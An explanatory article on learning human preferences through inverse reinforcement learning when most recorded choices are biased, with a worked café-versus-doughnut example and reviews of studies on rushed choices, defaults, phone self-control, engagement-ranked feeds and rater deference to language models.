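# Learning preferences when most of the observed behaviour is biased

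## The learning problem and its terms

Preference learning means inferring what a person values from what they do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces it through economics, where researchers have estimated preferences from recorded choices since the 1970s, and machine learning, where researchers took up the same task in 2000. Both fields mostly assume that people choose what they consider best, with some randomness. The problem gets much harder when something distorts nearly all the recorded choices in a consistent direction and the learner can trust few or none of them.

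*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a smoker who regrets the habit and wishes to stop, and points out that a model could predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what they value. A year's record might contain several thousand cigarettes and five days without any. A program that infers preferences from how often someone does something would conclude that the person much prefers smoking, and would very probably be right in predicting that they will smoke tomorrow.

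Researchers disagree about how common such smokers are. VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues (2024), in *Adult Smoking Cessation*, used a United States household survey and found that 67.7% of adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit and 53.3% had tried in the past year, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded. Lund and Saebo (2024), in *Challenges in legitimizing further measures against smoking in jurisdictions with robust infrastructure*, object that estimates near 70% tend to rest on a single survey question. Their own index, which combines four indicators including concrete plans and past attempts, put 48% of a sample of Norwegian smokers at low or very low interest in quitting and 33% at high or very high. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because both the countries and the measures differ. Still, a learner can't solve the problem by relying on what people say instead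 of what they do. Stating a wish is also behaviour, and for many smokers, smoking may reflect their preferences more accurately than what they say.

### Reward functions and planners

A *reward function* describes what a person values by assigning a number to each outcome or action, with higher numbers for better ones. Only comparisons between the numbers matter, so adding ten to all of them, or doubling all of them, doesn't change the person's best course of action. A *demonstration* is an observed choice, or sequence of actions, from which a learner infers what the person wants. It can be any behaviour, including lighting a cigarette, and need not show how to do something properly.

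Between the reward function and the demonstration stands the *planner*, the process, with all its errors, that turns what a person values into behaviour. Evans, in *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, makes the point that choices depend on beliefs and plans as well as on preferences, so false beliefs or poor plans make the preferences harder to recover. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the planner a formal definition. It is a function $p$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $\pi$, which is a rule for what to do in each situation:

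$$p(R) = \pi$$

The learner observes $\pi$, or samples from it, and tries to infer $R$. This gives one equation with two unknowns, which causes most of the difficulty.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the rewards, and the program finds good behaviour by trial and error.

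Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the Alignment Forum, set out a Bayesian version. The learner starts with a description of the states a person can be in, the actions open to the person in each state, and the way actions lead from one state to the next. For a driver these would be the positions of the car, the signals to the wheel and brake, and the physics of driving. The learner also needs a prior, meaning an initial weight on each candidate reward function. For each candidate it works out how a person with those values would behave, and so how probable each observed action $a_i$ was in its state $s_i$. Then it multiplies:

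$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(R)\,\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

Candidates for $R$ gain weight if they made the observed actions likely and lose weight otherwise. The factor $P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$ depends on the planner, because computing it requires some assumption about how people get from values to actions.

A system that imitated the smoker would keep buying cigarettes. Armstrong and Mindermann note that learning a reward function is better than imitating behaviour when the system has to outperform people or work in new surroundings. The method also works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is its largest published application, in which a team fitted a model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

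### The noisy-rational model

Most IRL work fills in the planner with the *noisy-rational model*, also known as Boltzmann rationality. The probability of an action rises exponentially with its value to the person:

$$P(a) \;\propto\; e^{\alpha\, EU(a)}$$

Here $EU(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$, the total reward the person can expect from it now and later. Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all available actions turns it into a probability. The parameter $\alpha$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\alpha = 0$ the person chooses at random. As $\alpha$ grows, the person chooses the best action more often, and at infinity they always choose it.

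With two options, the formula gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\alpha\Delta})$ that the person picks the better one, where $\Delta$ is its lead in expected utility. This probability is 73% when $\alpha\Delta = 1$ and 95% when $\alpha\Delta = 3$. Since $\alpha$ and $\Delta$ appear only as a product, we can't tell from these choices whether the person cares a little and chooses carefully or cares a lot and chooses sloppily. This ambiguity doesn't affect our ability to work out which option the person prefers.

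Economists derive the same formula from different assumptions. In Rawat and Rust's account, the person always takes the best option, but its value includes passing influences that the person feels and the observer can't see. If those influences follow a type 1 extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choices have the same probabilities, to the observer, as in the noisy-rational model. So the "error" in the model need not be a mistake by the person.

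### Noise and bias

*Noise* means random departures from the best choice, and it averages out with more data. Someone who takes the better of two routes to work 80% of the time may take the worse one three days in a row. Over a thousand days, though, they will take the better route close to 80% of the time, which makes their preference clear.

*Bias* is a systematic departure of behaviour from what would best serve the person's own reward function, and more data do not remove it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student wanted to finish but misjudged the time. Ten more late papers would only make a naive learner surer that the student likes missing deadlines. Under the formula, a noisy-rational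 person always picks the better of two options more than half the time, but a bias can keep that share below half however many choices are observed.

Under this definition, bias is judged against the person's own reward function. A smoker who knows the risks and judges the pleasure worth them is therefore not biased, even if a doctor disagrees. Lund and Saebo cite the researcher Skog's argument that most smokers are in this position because they weigh their conflicting motives and decide to continue.

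*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the planner the learner assumes and the planner the person has. The most common form is assuming noise where there is bias. Another is assuming the wrong bias, which Shah and colleagues illustrate with the same student. A learner that attributed the late nights to a weakness for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing until dawn.

### The problem stated

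The learner must recover a person's reward function $R$, up to the shifts and rescalings that make no difference, from two batches of demonstrations. The large batch contains $N$ demonstrations that the person produced through a biased planner unknown to the learner. The small batch contains $n$ *unbiased demonstrations*, which depart from the best choice only through noise, so the noisy-rational formula fits them. The number $n$ is far smaller than $N$ and may be zero.

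The learner does not know the biased planner, so it cannot invert the planner to use the large batch directly, and $n$ is too small for the learner to discard that batch.

The *trusted set* consists of the demonstrations, usually few, that are labelled or assumed to be unbiased, or that come with the true reward. A designer may mistakenly include biased choices in this set, and the learner will then treat their bias as the person's values.

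*Identifiability* is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one reward function, up to differences that don't matter. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour from an unknown planner would not. A solution therefore needs what they call a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what a person values, or about what counts as a mistake, that behaviour alone cannot supply. Davey's interview with Owain Evans in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (2018) includes an example in which you promise to clean the house but go to a party when a friend invites you at the last minute. Evans asks whether this is a bias or whether you value living for the moment, and watching you leave the house won't settle it.

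The *transfer assumption* is that a bias measured in some tasks or people has the same form in others. Any method that studies a bias in one place and corrects for it elsewhere depends on this assumption. Shah and colleagues adopt a version of it, assuming that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. They call this a strong assumption because people probably have different biases for different tasks.

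### Which choices the learner knows it can trust

A small trusted set is much more useful to a learner that can identify which data belong to it, so it helps to separate three cases.

In the *labelled case* the learner knows which choices are the trusted ones. Most methods that learn an unknown bias from examples need this information. One of Shah and colleagues' two approaches trains a model of the planner on tasks with known rewards, then uses the model to interpret behaviour on the remaining tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) can handle almost any kind of poor behaviour, but it too needs demonstrations with known rewards, and these must come from the same source as the ones it will later interpret. Some methods that weight demonstrations by quality also belong here. Discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning, which *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning*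 (2023) builds on, trains a classifier on a set of expert data and a set of unlabelled data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows theoretically that, given one optimal expert, adding several worse ones can considerably shrink the set of reward functions that fit.

In the *unlabelled case*, some of the observed choices are good, and the learner has to find out which. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022), the learner knows who produced each demonstration but not how skilled they are. It estimates each demonstrator's skill and the best policy together. But the model treats poor demonstrations as a drift towards uniformly random actions, which is noise in the sense above, so an error that all the demonstrators share would probably be mistaken for skill.

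Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, allow structured errors. They assume that every demonstrator mixes the same good behaviour with the same bad behaviour, in proportions that vary between demonstrators and that the learner doesn't know. The method uses this variation to separate the two behaviours, but the variation doesn't show which one is good, so even this method needs an expert to label at least one example. An older approach, which Pan and colleagues criticise, assumes that good data form the majority. When nearly all the choices are suspect, that assumption leads the learner to treat the bad behaviour as good.

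Where there is *no trusted set*, the method has to rely on an assumption about the planner instead. Evans and colleagues assume the general form of the bias and infer its strength along with the preferences. The other approach in Shah and colleagues assumes that the person is close to optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best achievable reward, and keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits. This assumes little, but somebody has to supply the limits, and if one is too strict, the true reward function may be excluded.

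### A running example

The arithmetic in later sections uses one example, with hypothetical percentages. A person regularly eats at either a vegetarian café or a doughnut shop, both from the simulated neighbourhood in which Evans and colleagues tried out their model. On reflection, such as when ordering the evening before, the person picks the café 75% of the time. When tempted, because they are hungry and can smell the doughnuts, they pick the café 30% of the time. The person was tempted in 95% of the recorded choices, so a record of 1,000 meals holds 950 tempted choices and 50 reflective ones.

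By stipulation, the reflective choices in this example are unbiased and a single reward function underlies both kinds of choice. With $\alpha$ set to 1, a 75% share means that the café's reward is higher by $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, and the learner is trying to estimate this difference. The stipulation is a normative assumption. Someone could hold that the person really likes the doughnuts and orders from the café to appear virtuous, and nothing in the 1,000 meals would refute this.

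In the labelled version of the example, the learner receives all 1,000 choices with the 50 reflective ones marked. In the unlabelled version, it receives the same choices without the marks, perhaps with the time and place of each order. In the version with no trusted set, it receives only the other 950.

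## Why most recorded choices are open to bias

Nobody has measured what share of all recorded behaviour is biased, and the 95% in the running example is invented. Researchers have measured bias in particular settings, such as the minutes people spend on a phone or the order of posts in a feed, but these measurements have no common unit, so they can't be averaged. A researcher can also call a choice biased only by comparing it with something that seems closer to what the person values, usually a slower choice, a choice made in advance or a survey answer, and choosing that comparison is a normative assumption. Still, there is good reason to expect bias to be common, because the behaviour that is easiest to record in bulk is mostly quick and habitual, and software prompts much of it.

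### Quick choices

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether people show more bias when they choose quickly, and whether a program that learns from quick choices picks it up. The bias they studied was favouritism towards people of one's own group. Their model of a click is close to the noisy-rational model:

$$P(\text{click}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u(1-bg)}}$$

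Here $u$ is the value of a post to the user, and $g$ is 1 if the poster belongs to another group and 0 otherwise. The strength of the bias is $b$, which in the model is larger when people choose fast. A post with $u = 2$ from the user's own group gets a click 88% of the time. If $b$ is 0.5, an equally valuable post from another group gets a click only 73% of the time, and recording more clicks would not close this gap.

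In their first experiment, 981 people picked four films from a list of recommendations, knowing they would get a link to watch one of them. Each recommendation carried a randomly assigned name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. Some participants had fifteen minutes and a clock that counted in minutes. Others had five minutes, a warning that this was not much time, and a clock that counted in milliseconds. Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, against a base rate of about 18%. For rushed participants, the difference was 3.1 points. Since the names were assigned at random, the merits of the films can't explain either difference.

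A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not reproduce this. Favouritism was 0.8 points among the unhurried and 0.5 among the rushed, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Yet when the researchers trained ranking programs on these choices, the program trained on rushed choices placed own-group recommendations 3.3 places above the others, compared with 1.9 places for the program trained on unhurried ones. In the first experiment the gaps were 2.7 places for rushed choices and about 1 for unhurried ones. Agan and colleagues explain that a program averages over many choices, which removes random variation that can hide a small bias, and that ranking turns small differences in click rates into whole places. That is plausible, but the rushed men had shown no more favouritism than the unhurried ones, so the larger gap for the program trained on their choices may be partly due to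 chance in the training data.

Agan (2025) has since registered a larger trial under the same title, with 3,200 white men and a one-minute limit for some of the rushed participants. According to the registration, the trial can reliably detect a difference between rushed and unhurried favouritism only if it is at least 2.1 points. The difference in the first experiment was 1.7 points, so even the larger trial could miss an effect of that size.

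The team also audited Facebook. Assistants recorded the first 60 posts in the News Feed of 662 American users, who rated how much they wanted to see each post that came from a person. Among posts that users wanted equally, Facebook placed those by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. The audit found no such gap in People You May Know, which suggests new friends, and the data from 436 users rule out a gap of more than about 0.19 places. When the researchers repeated the audit with 200 users in India, defining groups by religion, the gap was 1.11 places in News Feed. They again found no detectable gap in friend suggestions, though with a wider margin of error.

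In a separate survey, people reported thinking harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post, which fits the theory that speed makes the difference. But the two features differ in many other ways, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge, and they also measured preferences differently for each. Users rated how much they wanted to see each post, but for friend suggestions they rated how familiar the person was, which is a rather poor measure of wanting someone as a friend.

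Real systems often use a mix of quick and careful behaviour. Agan and colleagues cite a press report that TikTok ranked videos by a weighted sum of predicted likes, comments and playing time. Letting a video run takes less thought than writing a comment, and a survey of 576 adults found that people give very different amounts of thought to different online actions.

### Defaults, mistaken beliefs and norms

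Like hurry, the default, meaning what happens if the person does nothing, can steer a choice. The standard example in economics is Madrian and Shea's study of an American company that began to enrol new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically. Participation rose sharply, although employees could still opt out. A learner that took enrolment as a sign of how much people value saving would wrongly infer that the new employees valued it more than those hired before the change.

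Defaults affect online records too. X, formerly Twitter, shows users an algorithmic feed by default, though they can switch to a chronological one. La Nación's *Algoritmo de X (antes Twitter) promueve contenido conservador* reports that 76% of participants in a large experiment on X had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment began. Presumably some preferred it and others had never thought about the setting, but their recorded choices look the same.

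False beliefs can distort even slow, careful choices. *Data for IRL*, a post from a summer research programme of the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, gives the example of someone who takes a long route because they don't know about the shortcut. A learner that assumes the person knows about the shortcut may infer that something along the long route attracts them.

The post also lists social norms, which can lead people to act against their own values, and manipulation, such as a drug that makes a peaceful person aggressive. It concludes that any dataset will probably contain such influences. But it offers examples rather than measurements, so it supports the claim that few datasets are entirely free of bias better than the claim that most choices within a dataset are biased. It recommends collecting data from many settings, since a value that someone acts on in one setting but ignores in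 another may be a norm. It also warns against relying on social media data just because it is easy to gather.

### Self-control

In the running example, hunger and the smell of doughnuts pull the person away from what they would have ordered the evening before. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report an experiment measuring a similar pull in phone use. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and had them install an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

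Some participants could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, and six weeks after the payments stopped they still spent 12 minutes a day less than the control group. So use today raises use later, which economists call habit formation. Other participants got a feature that let them set daily limits on each app, starting the next day. Nobody paid them to use it, but 89% did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People who expected to follow their own plans would have little reason to pay for such limits.

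Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to both results to estimate the total effect. They estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the 22 minutes that the limits removed, so the figure depends heavily on the model. The original article reports that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems, which may explain the gap, because someone who underestimates the problem will set limits that are too loose. However, the researchers guided participants through setting limits to match their ideal use, and they think the feature would have had a smaller effect without this guidance.

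The 31% is a share of minutes, so a learner can't treat it as the chance that a given choice is biased. If someone wants to spend 100 minutes a day on apps but spends 145, 31% of that time is excess, even if they open each app for a good reason and just stay too long. People also differ widely from the average. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 for 13%. A learner that subtracted 31% from everyone's use would be wrong about both groups.

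The estimate may not hold for other people or for today's apps. The experiment took place early in the Covid-19 pandemic, before short videos became so common, and its participants had volunteered. When Allcott and colleagues reweighted the sample to match US demographics, the estimate rose.

Results on self-control in other tasks have been less consistent. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) repeated a study by Ariely and Wertenbroch on whether deadlines reduce procrastination, this time with adult participants, and did not reproduce the original results. A designer who finds a self-control problem in one task therefore has to check for it separately in other tasks.

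### Systems that learn from clicks and influence them

A recommender system is a program that chooses which posts, videos or products to show someone. It usually learns from engagement, meaning clicks and other reactions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares the tweets such a system picks with what users say they want. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

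Overall, users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets in the engagement-ranked set lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Those political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues note that in Twitter's own tests, the engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the site. A learner that measured preference by time on the site would therefore conclude that users preferred the whole ranking, including its political tweets, although their survey answers suggest they preferred the political tweets in the chronological set.

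The survey answers may be wrong too. A person may enjoy angry political posts and prefer not to admit it, or may get tired of answering questions about twenty tweets. Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the tweets each user had rated highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. So people's considered answers can also favour their own group, and it's hard to say whether that is a bias or a value.

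Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment that avoids some of this difficulty by changing what people saw. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts. The researchers found that diversifying feeds this way reduced exposure to toxic content, while people enjoyed the platform about as much. This suggests that clicks on toxic posts had overstated how much people valued them, although enjoyment was again measured by a survey.

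The clicks also determine what people see next, which can make a small bias look much larger. Suppose a feed starts with equal numbers of angry and calm posts, and a user clicks on 30% of the angry ones and 20% of the calm ones, although on reflection they prefer the calm ones. Each day the system sets the mix of posts in proportion to the previous day's clicks. After five updates, angry posts make up 88% of the feed and get 92% of the clicks, although the user's habits and preferences have not changed. A learner that knows what the feed displayed can divide clicks by posts shown and recover the 30% and 20%. This removes the effect of the feedback loop but not the original bias, because the user still clicks more often on the kind of post they like less.

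Agan and colleagues found signs of this kind of build-up among 104 Facebook users. People of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten posts Facebook showed, and 59.9% of the last ten posts users had reacted to. 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026) reports a study of 715 American X users, which found that reactions to infuriating posts, especially replies, make such posts more visible. A user who replies to object to a post therefore sends the system the same signal as one who replies to agree.

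The system can also be wrong about why someone is watching. Davey reports that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci watched videos of Trump rallies to learn about his appeal to voters, and then found white nationalist propaganda in her YouTube queue.

Recommendations also affect choices that look more deliberate, such as which accounts to follow. The News Minute's *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you more right-wing* describes the experiment on X, in which Germain Gauthier and his colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The abstract, quoted in LaStoria's *The Political effects of X's feed algorithms* (2026), states that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching it off. This complicates Milli and colleagues' comparison, because their chronological tweets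 came from accounts that the users followed and, as they acknowledge, Twitter's ranking may have influenced those follows.

The new follows may not be biased. The algorithm also changed some of the users' political opinions, such as their view of the war in Ukraine, though not their party identification. If it changed what they value, the accounts they now follow may accurately reflect their current values. The follows are weaker evidence of those values if the algorithm only changed what users noticed, and a record of clicks and follows would look the same in both cases.

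### Long demonstrations

Many demonstrations consist of a sequence of steps, and a small risk of bias at each step adds up. If each step is free of bias with probability 0.95, independently of the others, then a demonstration of $k$ steps is wholly unbiased with probability

$$0.95^k$$

If each step of a demonstration is free of bias 95% of the time, independently of the others, a 20-step demonstration has a 36% chance of being wholly unbiased, and a 50-step demonstration has an 8% chance. The chance falls below half at 14 steps. For nine in ten 50-step demonstrations to be wholly unbiased, each step would have to be free of bias about 99.8% of the time.

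These figures assume that each step is biased independently of the others, which is probably wrong for people. Someone who is tired or upset is likely to make several biased choices in a row. If the biased 5% of steps all fell in the same few demonstrations, 95% of demonstrations could be completely unbiased, however long they were. So the figures show how quickly a small risk can accumulate, but they aren't estimates for any real dataset.

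One biased step also doesn't necessarily spoil the rest of a demonstration, because IRL scores each action given the state the person was in when they took it. If a driver misses an exit out of habit and then takes the best route from there, the rest of the trip is still good evidence of their preferences. But the learner would need a way to identify the biased step, and some biases affect every step. A driver who wrongly believes that a bridge is closed may plan the whole route around that belief.

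Cutting demonstrations into short pieces would leave more of the pieces free of bias, but each would contain less information. In an example from *Data for IRL*, a learner sees only part of a path through a small simulated world. That part would be optimal for six different reward locations, so the learner can't work out which one the person was heading for, even if the person is perfectly rational.

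### Paid raters

Developers of AI systems also pay people to evaluate what the systems produce. These raters have more time than someone scrolling through a feed, but they are often judging an answer in a field they don't know. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied how well people judge such answers when they believe the system is usually right. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

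In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants gave a probability for each answer, talked to an OpenAI language model about the question, and then revised their probabilities. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right on three of the four.

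Over the conversation, the average probability that participants gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. Their odds on its answer went up by a factor of about 4.5 when the model was right and about 2.2 when it was wrong. So they could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but on average they moved towards the wrong ones too. They ended up right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone.

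Participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions where it was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. In a second study, 106 freelancers spent around twenty minutes per question researching the model's answers online. The research made them more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones. Giving half of them a list of checks suggested by the model didn't improve their accuracy.

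Much of this deference was reasonable. Participants in the first study were right only 55% of the time on their own, so they would have been right more often if they had always agreed with the model. But deference leads raters to make the same errors, so collecting more ratings would not remove them.

These raters judged whether a single answer was correct, but many preference datasets come from people who pick the better of two outputs. If the same model wrote both, trusting the model doesn't favour either of them, so the result may not apply to these datasets. Raters who compare outputs may well have other biases, such as favouring confident wording, but this experiment didn't test for them. Recchia and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. A stronger model would be right more often, which makes deferring to it more sensible, but its remaining mistakes would probably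 be harder for a non-expert to notice.

### Choices that do reflect preferences

Some people doubt that biases of this kind are common. Astral Codex Ten's *Here's Why Automaticity Is Real Actually* replies to the pseudonymous blogger Literal Banana, who argues that nudges, priming (influencing behaviour through cues that people barely notice) and most "cognitive biases" are not real. The failed replication on deadlines and the null result in the second film experiment give this view some support. It is harder to reconcile with the phone experiment, where people paid for help carrying out their own plans.

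A more moderate objection is that much everyday behaviour is simple and reflects preferences fairly well. Someone who has bought the same tea for ten years, with the alternatives on the same shelf, probably likes it. The model of 110 million Google Maps trips improved route recommendations by learning from ordinary driving. Even in the studies that found bias, much of the behaviour matched what people said they wanted. About 42% of participants in the phone experiment did not want to change how much they used their phones, and News Feed rankings rose with users' ratings of the posts.

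How much the bias matters also depends on what the learner has to find out. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems on social media cost American users about $20 billion a year. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year beyond what they pay. A learner would be right to conclude from people's behaviour that they value social media, but it would go wrong if it had to decide how many more minutes to offer them.

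Other apparent biases may be sensible ways to save effort. Suppose that comparing every film on a list takes ten minutes and leads to a slightly better evening. Someone who picks from the first few titles may be doing what is best for them, given the time they save. If the reward function accounts for the time spent comparing, the choice isn't biased. A learner that leaves this time out will still misinterpret the choice, and may infer that the person particularly likes the films at the top of the list.

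## What happens when biased choices are treated as noisy ones

Suppose a learner ignores the bias and fits the noisy-rational model to every recorded choice. In the running example, 95% of the choices are tempted, with a café share of 30%, and the rest are reflective, with a café share of 75%, so the café's share of the whole record is

$$0.95 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.75 = 0.3225$$

The learner must conclude from a café share of 32.25% that the person prefers doughnuts. With $\alpha = 1$, it infers that the doughnut shop's reward is 0.74 higher than the café's, when the café's is actually 1.10 higher. Estimating $\alpha$ as well wouldn't help, because in the learner's model the option with the higher reward is chosen more often at every positive $\alpha$.

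### Why more data doesn't help

The learner's estimate of how often the person would choose the café on reflection has two kinds of error. The random part shrinks as the number of choices, $N$, grows. Its typical size, the standard error, is $\sqrt{0.3225 \times 0.6775 / N}$, which is 1.5 percentage points for 1,000 choices and about 0.5 for 10,000. The systematic part, the gap between 32.25% and the true 75%, stays at 42.75 points however large $N$ becomes. The typical combined error is 45 points with ten choices and 43 points with 10,000.

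The learner does become more confident with more data. With 10,000 choices, its 95% confidence interval for the café's share runs from 31.3% to 33.2%, so it all but rules out the truth. A Bayesian learner reaches that point after far fewer choices. Suppose it considers only two candidates, one in which the café is better by 1.10 and one in which the doughnut shop is better by the same amount. Each café meal triples the odds of the first candidate, and each doughnut meal triples the odds of the second. After 20 meals, six of them at the café, the odds are 6,561 to 1 in favour of the wrong candidate.

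*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a learner that assumes the wrong planner still infers a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the person's own. Here the learner infers a doughnut lead of 0.74, which reproduces the café's overall share exactly, so the fit gives no warning that the assumed planner is wrong.

The learner gets the direction of the preference right only if enough of the choices are unbiased. If the unbiased share is $q$, the café's overall share is $0.75q + 0.30(1-q)$, which passes one half when

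$$q > \frac{0.50 - 0.30}{0.75 - 0.30} \approx 0.44$$

| Unbiased share of choices | Café's share of all choices | Café's inferred lead (true lead 1.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32.25% | −0.74 |
| 25% | 41.25% | −0.35 |
| 44.4% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 57% | 0.28 |
| 80% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 100% | 75% | 1.10 |

The 44% figure depends on how strong the temptation is. If the tempted person still picked the café 45% of the time, an unbiased share of 17% would be enough. If they picked it only 10% of the time, the learner would need 62%.

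Skalse and Abate (2022) proved a general version of this condition in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume unlimited data, so that only misspecification can cause errors. A learner that uses the noisy-rational model is then guaranteed to find the best course of action if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other and sometimes takes each of the others. The guarantee fails if the best action is not the most frequent one in even a single situation, so one habitual mistake is enough to break it. With two options, "more often than any other" means more than half the time, which gives the 44% threshold. With four options, 40% could be enough if the person picked each of the others 20% of the time.

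The guarantee covers only which action is best. At an unbiased share of 60%, the learner correctly prefers the café but estimates its lead as 0.28 instead of 1.10. If the café were a longer walk, and this lowered its value by 0.5, the learner would wrongly send the person to the doughnut shop. Skalse and Abate show that the learner is guaranteed to rank all possible courses of action correctly only if its sole mistake is the value of $\alpha$.

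### Good predictions and wrong values

Testing the learner on more meals from the same record wouldn't reveal the problem, because the person was tempted at 95% of those too. The problem would appear in a new situation, such as ordering lunch the evening before. The learner would order doughnuts, but the person would pick the café three times in four.

Steinhardt and Evans argue that any learner trained only to predict recorded actions can easily make mistakes like this. The data never include people's values, so the learner isn't penalized for getting them wrong as long as its predictions are accurate. Steinhardt and Evans describe three things a learner can get wrong about a person: what the person can do, what they know and what they are planning.

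If a learner wrongly assumes that an action was available to someone, it may infer that the person badly wanted to avoid that action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a finding by Freedman, Shah and Dragan that mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic.

A learner's mistakes about what a person knows are probably more common. In one of Steinhardt and Evans' examples, someone walks to a café without knowing that it has closed, and the learner concludes that they wanted a walk. Someone else takes a drug that is widely known not to work. They may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want one of its side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. A third person keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them, and a learner might infer that resetting passwords is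 the goal.

A person's knowledge can also change during observation. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that several well-known methods for handling human error assume that a person's behaviour stays fixed. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) tested what happens when it changes. A simulated person learned by trial and error to move around a five-by-five grid with two rewards, and the learner had to infer the size of each reward from 25 possible combinations. A learner that assumed fixed behaviour started with a 4% probability on the right combination and had barely improved on that after observing 181 attempts. The earliest attempts misled it most, which supports the common practice of letting people practise before recording them.

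A learner that modelled the person as learning usually did much better, even with the wrong value for a setting of the learning process. When the person's true setting was 0.5, the learner gave the right combination a probability of at least 20% for any assumed value from 0 to 0.8. So in this task, assuming the right kind of planner mattered more than getting its details right.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found something similar when it compared learners that knew a simulated person's bias with learners that assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a better one is too far ahead for them to take into account. A noisily rational person would do this only if the nearby reward were almost as good, so a learner that assumes noisy rationality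 infers that it is.

### Long-term plans

Plans can mislead a learner because much of what people do for a distant goal is unpleasant in itself. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A learner that thinks the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A learner that understands the goal could reach 100%, but small errors in its account of the plan might bring it below 99%, and the wrong theory would then score higher on the usual measure, predictive accuracy. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, the wrong theory would predict that the person would keep doing the boring task.

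Steinhardt and Evans find it reasonable to object that real behaviour contains more clues. Someone studying for an exam studies differently from someone reading for pleasure, so a learner that accounts for the goal should predict the details better. Their counterexample is language modelling. Linguists' theory implied that programs that represent sentences as trees should predict text best, but simpler programs that treated text as a sequence of words did better.

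The available records make plans even harder to detect. Online services hold many short records of different people and fewer long histories of one person, and even the long histories leave out most of what happens offline. A service might record a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam they pass or the job they get as a result.

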